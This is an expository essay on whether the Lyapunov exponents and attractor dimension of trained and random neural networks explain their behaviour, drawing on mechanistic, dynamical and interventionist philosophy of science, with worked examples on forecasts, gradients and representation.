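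A matching Lyapunov spectrum does not guarantee correct output, because changing the readout leaves the spectrum the same as long as the feedback to the network does not change. The match also holds only for the attractor on which the researcher measured it. Hart notes that a successful network may have other, untrained attractors that it reaches from different starting states.

The dimension alone is a weaker test than the spectrum. In *Dynamics Creation through Neural Dynamical Transfer Learning*, Ma, Ge and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder, not a recurrent network, to blend the equations of pairs of chaotic systems. As they mixed the Lorenz system with the related Chen system, the Kaplan-Yorke dimension stayed nearly constant, while the largest exponent ranged from 0.007 to 0.305 across the chaotic mixtures.

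The Kaplan–Yorke formula explains most of the dimension's constancy. The Lorenz system's third exponent is about 16 times as large in magnitude as its first, so halving the first only lowers the dimension from 2.06 to 2.03. The dimension must change at the most extreme mixture, where the largest exponent was −1.054 and the formula gives a dimension of 0.

Ma and colleagues also estimated the dimension from sampled states with TwoNN, leaving out neighbours that were close in time. When they blended the Lorenz system with another related system, Lv's, both dimensions varied smoothly with the mixture. TwoNN does not depend on the ranking of exponents, so surplus exponents cannot directly distort its estimate, and it is a useful second check on a trained reservoir. For Lorenz-like attractors, though, it would have trouble distinguishing a dimension of 2.06 from 2.09 because the attractors' layers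 are so thin.

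## Whether a measured dimension explains what a network does

Finding that a trained network has an attractor dimension of 5 is not enough to show that the network performs its task because its dynamics are five-dimensional. Networks can have the same Lyapunov exponents and produce different output, or have different exponents and produce the same output. These facts rule out the simplest versions of the explanation, though the exponents may still explain something about what a network does.

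### The same exponents with different output

In one system of two variables, x₁ and x₂, the state circles the origin once every 2π time units, and its distance r from the origin obeys dr/dt = r − r³. After any small push off the circle of radius 1, the state returns to it. The Lyapunov exponents are 0 for the direction of motion and −2 for the return to the circle, and the attractor's dimension is 1. A readout of x₁ gives cos t.

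Recoding the state as y₁ = x₁ + x₂² and y₂ = x₂ leaves the exponents at 0 and −2, because the change is smooth and reversible (x₁ = y₁ − y₂²). But the same readout, which still reports the first variable, now gives cos t + sin² t. Each cycle of this waveform has two peaks of height 1.25 with a dip to 1 between them, while the old waveform had a single peak.

The recoded system is not a tanh network, but the exponents don't determine the output among tanh networks either. Reversing the signs of all the incoming and outgoing weights of any one unit in a random tanh network gives another tanh network with equally strong weights and exactly the same spectrum. The unit's weight to itself changes sign twice and so stays the same. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the unit's current changes sign and the rest of the network behaves as before. If the readout adds this unit's activity to that of another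 unit with nearly identical activity, the reversal reduces the output from about twice that activity to almost nothing.

Renumbering the units also preserves the spectrum. By combining renumbering with sign reversal, one can turn the weight matrix of a typical ten-unit network into about 1.9 billion others with the same spectrum. The count is 2⁹ × 10! because reversing the signs of all ten units at once leaves the matrix unchanged.

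This argument refutes the idea that a spectrum is enough to explain a network's output. It applies equally to the number of fixed points and to any other property that a change of coordinates preserves. It also relies on keeping the readout fixed, since recoding the readout along with the state restores the old output. An explanation of the output therefore has to include the readout.

The exponents limit what any readout can produce. A network that rests at a fixed point under constant input cannot generate a lasting rhythm, whatever its readout weights are. A network on a closed orbit cannot generate two rhythms whose periods have no common multiple. The entropy rate sets a similar limit, because the output is a function of the state and cannot produce new information faster than the state does. For example, if a network without input is to produce a sequence of bits that looks like fair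 coin tosses, one per step, Ruelle's inequality requires its positive exponents to add up to at least ln 2, about 0.69 per step. If they add up to 0.1, no readout will work. The exponents can therefore rule out some functions without showing which of the remaining ones the network computes.

### The same output with different exponents

A network's dimension can easily be changed without changing what the network does, by adding a chaotic network that has no connections to the original and that the readout ignores. If the original has dimension 1 and the added network has dimension 50, the pair has a dimension of at least 51, but the output is the same as before.

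In a trained network, the activity that matters and the activity that the readout ignores may run through the same units, so there is no simple way to leave the ignored activity out of the dimension, as one could with idle units. Less contrived cases also show that networks can do the same thing with different dynamics. Three training methods gave networks with different exponents for the same oscillation, and the three gecko networks held the same picture with different attractors.

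These cases show that a network's dimension cannot be inferred from its task, but a particular network's dimension may still explain something about that network. Similarly, a short circuit can explain one fire although lightning explains another. A researcher who claims that a task requires five dimensions must show that every network that performs it has at least five. Some tasks do have such a lower limit. For example, a network without input needs at least three dimensions to generate three rhythms with no common period. A task cannot set an upper limit for networks with spare units, because those units can always add chaotic activity that doesn't affect the task. A high measured dimension is therefore weak evidence that a task is complicated.

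### What philosophers ask of an explanation

Philosophers of science disagree about what makes a model explain something rather than just describe it, and a measured dimension meets some of their criteria but not others.

#### Parts and causes

Mechanists set the strictest standard, holding that to explain a phenomenon is to identify the parts and activities that produce it. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) require "a plausible mapping between elements in the model and elements in the mechanism". The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities or organisation, and the mathematical dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between parts. They add that a model explains better when it includes more of the relevant detail.

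An artificial network's update rule meets this standard, since every variable is a unit and every weight is a connection. A Lyapunov exponent does not correspond to any unit or connection. Kaplan and Craver treat variables for a system's overall behaviour as compact descriptions, so the exponent would not meet their standard even as a property of the whole mechanism. By that standard, the weights and the slopes of tanh explain how the network responds to disturbances, and the exponents only describe that response.

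Mechanistic explanation usually divides a system into parts with separate functions, which is difficult for some networks. Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, report a rule of thumb from the philosopher William Bechtel that this will be difficult when the parts do not perform distinct operations and the behaviour comes mainly from nonlinear interactions. Both are true of a chaotic random network, whose units are statistically identical and whose fastest-growing disturbance involves about a third of them. A list of a million weights would satisfy Kaplan and Craver's mapping condition but would not make it any clearer why the network is chaotic.

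Woodward's *Mechanistic Explanation* describes a feature of mechanisms, "fine-tunedness of organization", that helps separate the cases. Redrawing all the weights of a large random network barely changes its Lyapunov spectrum, so its chaos does not depend on a finely tuned arrangement. Shuffling the weights of Laje and Buonomano's trained networks destroyed their stability, so that stability depended heavily on the arrangement. It therefore makes sense to look for a mechanism behind the trained networks' stability and a statistical explanation of the random networks' chaos.

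#### Dynamics without parts

The philosopher Timothy van Gelder argued in 1995 that cognition might be better understood through differential equations than through computation. He and Robert Port called dynamical and computational systems "fundamentally different kinds of systems", in a passage that *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* quotes. According to Chemero and Silberstein, a dynamical model is explanatory if it is "accurate enough to describe observed phenomena and to predict what would have happened" in other circumstances.

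One example is an experiment in which two people sat facing each other and moved their fingers up and down. Their movements were out of phase while their eyes were closed but spontaneously became synchronised when they opened them. The dynamical model needs only one parameter, whether the eyes are open, and leaves out the retina, the nerves and the muscles.

Critics of dynamical explanation reply that prediction is not explanation, since a barometer predicts storms without explaining them. Meyer (2020), in *The Non-mechanistic Option*, defends dynamical explanation against this objection and against the charges that dynamical models lack causal relevance and genuine laws. Zednik (2011), in *Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, challenges the usual view that dynamical explanations explain a phenomenon by deriving it from a general law.

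Even if the dynamicists are right, their criterion gives only limited support to the claim that a network's dimension explains its behaviour. The criterion applies to models, and a network's dynamical model is its update rule. The exponents are computed from that rule but predict far less, because a list of average growth rates is not enough to reconstruct a trajectory. One can therefore accept that a network's equations explain its behaviour and deny that its dimension does.

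#### Why many systems behave alike

Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, defends explanations that deliberately leave out mechanistic detail. Many neurons, from crabs to mammals, share class I excitability, in which the firing rate rises smoothly from zero as the input current increases, though their molecular make-up differs greatly. There are more than 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of ion channel.

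In 1986 Ermentrout and Kopell proved that all models in which firing begins through one particular change in the dynamics can be transformed into the same equation,

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) r,

where θ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle and r represents the input. Ross argues that the equation alone might only describe the neurons, and that the explanation comes from combining it with the proof that their differences drop out. This answers a question about why different systems behave alike. Kaplan and Craver's standard suits a different question, why one particular neuron fires as it does. Ross takes the distinction from the philosopher Robert Batterman, who studied similar explanations in physics. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* calls a group of systems that behave alike despite physical differences a universality class.

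A shared dimension is not enough for this kind of explanation. Substituting x = tan(θ/2) turns Ermentrout and Kopell's equation into x′ = x² + r, and for positive r the neuron fires once every π/√r units of time. Its firing rate, √r/π, therefore rises continuously from zero, while the Lyapunov exponent stays at 0 and the dimension at 1. A class II neuron, whose firing starts abruptly at a rate well above zero, also has dimension 1 when it fires regularly, so the dimension doesn't distinguish the two classes that neuroscientists want to explain.

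Clark's theory of random networks is closer to Ross's pattern, because it shows that the details of the individual weights average out when a network is large. This explains why different random networks with the same coupling strength have the same dimension per unit, so the dimension in this case is the phenomenon being explained.

#### Intervening on an exponent

In Woodward's interventionist theory, a cause makes a difference to its effect, and an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. Hitchcock and Woodward specify that an intervention must affect the outcome only through the explanatory variables. Controlled experiments are designed to approximate such interventions.

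An experimenter can change an exponent only by changing the weights or the input, and many different changes produce the same exponent. The question "what if the largest exponent were −0.2?" has a definite answer only if all of those changes have the same effect on the outcome of interest. Otherwise, the experimenter has to specify which change to make. The sign-reversal example shows that the question has no definite answer when the outcome is the network's output.

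Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that interventionism readily accepts high-level variables as relevant, but that its early versions seem unable to show that these variables ever explain better than low-level ones. The problem applies to networks. Anyone who knows all the weights and the update rule can, in principle, answer every question that the Lyapunov exponents answer, and many others. If an exponent has an advantage, it is that it identifies which property of a million weights matters for a given outcome.

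### Four things to explain

Chemero and Silberstein recommend pluralism because mechanistic and dynamical explanations address different questions about the same system. It is therefore reasonable to choose a question before judging whether the exponents help explain the network. The table uses three made-up spectra to show which quantities are relevant to forecasts and gradients.

| Exponents | Dimension | Sum of positive exponents | Time for an error to grow 1,000-fold | Growth of gradients over 100 time units |
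|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0, −0.2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 69 | 2 × 10⁴ |
| 1, 0, −2 | 2.5 | 1 | 6.9 | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0, −0.2, −0.2 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 69 | 2 × 10⁴ |

#### Why a network answers reliably

A network answers reliably if noise and differences in its starting state do not change its response to a given input. Suppose that every step multiplies a disturbance by e^λ, with λ negative, and adds fresh noise of standard deviation σ. The accumulated disturbance then settles at a standard deviation of

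σ / √(1 − e^(2λ)).

This is 1.08σ for λ = −1, 2.3σ for λ = −0.1 and 7.1σ for λ = −0.01. The exponent can therefore be used to make definite predictions about what would happen if the network contracted faster or more slowly. In a real network the contraction varies from step to step, so the formula is only a guide.

Saying that a network recovers from a small disturbance because its largest Lyapunov exponent is negative is partly circular, since the exponent is by definition the rate at which tiny disturbances grow or shrink. The exponent still adds information, because a value computed from the Jacobians along one run also applies to other small disturbances and other runs on the same attractor. But explaining why the exponent is negative requires the mechanism, such as strong input that pushes units onto the flat parts of the tanh curve.

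The explanation also covers only small disturbances. The three-bit memory has negative exponents throughout, yet a large enough pulse changes what it stores. The dimension gives no information here beyond what the exponent gives. For a given input, it is 0 at both λ = −1 and λ = −0.01, although the accumulated noise differs almost sevenfold between the two.

#### Why forecasts fail after a certain time

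The case for the exponents is strongest here. If a forecast starts with an error ε and becomes useless when the error reaches a size E, it lasts for about

(1/λ₁) ln(E/ε).

The largest Lyapunov exponent of the Lorenz system is λ₁ = 0.906, so measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by ln(10)/λ₁, or about 2.5 time units, however precise the measurement already was. This explains why better instruments extend forecasts so little. Any change to the system that doubles λ₁ halves the gain, so the interventionist question has a definite answer. The formula also applies to very different chaotic systems, because λ₁ is the only property of the system it depends on.

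The formula gives a typical time until a forecast fails, but an individual forecast can last longer or fail sooner because errors grow at different rates in different parts of the attractor. A network trained to imitate the system also makes a small new error at every step. If the rule it learned is wrong enough to take it to a different attractor, its exponents may be a poor guide to when the forecast fails.

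The first two rows of the table have the same dimension, but their forecasts differ tenfold in length. The dimension determines how much more information a more precise measurement has to contain. If the Kaplan-Yorke value is the true information dimension, specifying the state ten times more finely takes about 6.8 extra bits for the Lorenz system and about 50 for a system of dimension 15. The largest exponent determines how much this extra precision lengthens the forecast.

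#### Why gradients explode

Gradients through time and Lyapunov exponents come from the same product of Jacobians. Changing the largest exponent necessarily changes the long-run growth of that product, so Hitchcock and Woodward's idea of an intervention that acts through one variable on another does not apply. The connection is mathematical rather than causal, but it still explains the growth, because a small positive average rate compounded over many steps is enough to produce it.

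This explanation should also satisfy a mechanist, because backpropagation multiplies an error signal by the Jacobians one after another, so each factor corresponds to an operation that the computer performs. The causal part starts afterwards, when very large or very small gradients produce bad weight updates. Gradient flossing is evidence about that part because it intervenes on the exponents.

Attractor dimension does not explain exploding gradients. In the table, two networks of dimension 2.5 have gradient growth factors that differ by about 39 orders of magnitude, while two networks with different dimensions have the same gradient growth.

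#### Why this input produces this output

If a network answers "left" to one stimulus and "right" to another but has the same long-run exponents for both, those exponents cannot explain why the answers differ. The explanation has to involve something that varies with the stimulus, such as the region of state space that the input drives the network into, along with the readout that maps that region to an answer. When exponents do vary with the input, as finite-time exponents do in the puzzle-solving models, they help explain how long the model takes but not which answer it gives.

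Strongly negative conditional Lyapunov exponents can explain why an old input no longer affects the output, but not what the network does with a recent one.

### Dimension and representation

Many explanations of input and output refer to representations, internal states that stand for something, such as a stored digit or the direction of an animal's head. The philosopher William Ramsey argues that we should call a state a representation only if we can identify how the system uses it to stand in for something. A correlation between the state and something outside the system is not enough.

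A low attractor dimension does not by itself explain what a network does. A network whose attractor is a one-dimensional loop could use its position on the loop to track the time since a signal, or it could oscillate without anything in the network or its readout depending on that position. An attractor of dimension 0 can also represent information. In a network that stores three bits, each resting state stands for one combination of bits, and the readout uses that state to report them.

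A network can represent a variable even if its attractor dimension is high. For example, it could keep one number in the average activity of many units while the remaining activity fluctuates chaotically in fifty dimensions. A readout that takes the average could reliably estimate the number, as long as the fluctuations cancelled. To find out whether the network uses the number, an experimenter has to move the state as if the number had changed, leave the input alone, and check whether the output changes accordingly.

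Chemero and Silberstein describe a long dispute about dynamics and representation. Walter Freeman and his colleagues modelled activity in the rabbit's olfactory bulb, which processes smells, as a chaotic system that odours perturb. Freeman argued that most of the dynamics come from the brain itself, and concluded that cognitive systems do not represent their environments. Chemero and Silberstein sympathise with this view, and complain that the usual notion of representation is so weak that almost any mechanism has parts that fit it. But they acknowledge that other researchers have found representations in models that were supposed to contain none, and that opponents of representation have no way to settle the matter.

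Conditional exponents are more relevant to Freeman's argument than the dimension. If they are positive, the same odour can leave the network in different states, so the detailed state cannot reliably represent the odour. A coarser feature, such as which part of the attractor the state occupies, could still do so. If the conditional exponents are negative and the network has only one response to each input, its state is a function of the input's history. The state could then represent the input, but this dependence does not establish that it does. The state of a bridge swaying in the wind also depends on the wind's history, but nothing in the bridge uses that state to represent the wind.

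### High dimension and short explanations

If specifying the state of a network on its attractor takes 100 numbers, then no model with three variables can reproduce the network's motion, provided that the measured dimension is the true one. A short explanation of the network may still exist, because the rule for how those 100 numbers change can be short.

A system with a high dimension can have a short description. The 21 units that each follow the doubling rule have dimension 21, and a million such units would have dimension one million, but the same one-line rule describes both systems. The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation is also short, although its dimension is about 15 on one ring and larger on longer rings. Clark's equations use a few functions of time to describe a random network of unlimited dimension.

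Low-dimensional systems can also need long descriptions. A network could settle into a closed orbit that plays back an hour of recorded speech before repeating. Its attractor would have dimension 1, but describing the orbit would require the whole recording. The same is true on a smaller scale of the handwriting networks, where the shape of the path matters much more than its dimension.

Part of the pessimistic argument still holds, but it concerns the entropy rate. The Lorenz system's entropy rate is 1.31 bits per time unit, so following one trajectory for 1,000 time units at a fixed precision takes about 1,310 bits, and a typical trajectory has no shorter record at that precision. Although the rule for how the state moves is very short, there is no short explanation of why the state is exactly where it is after a long time.

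Unlike the rules in all these examples, a trained network's rule may be long. Its million weights could follow a simple pattern that nobody has found, or they could have no short description. The attractor dimension does not distinguish between these possibilities, since in principle either kind of network can have a dimension of 1 or 100. Someone looking for a short explanation has to try simplifying the weights and check whether the simplified network still gives the right answers.
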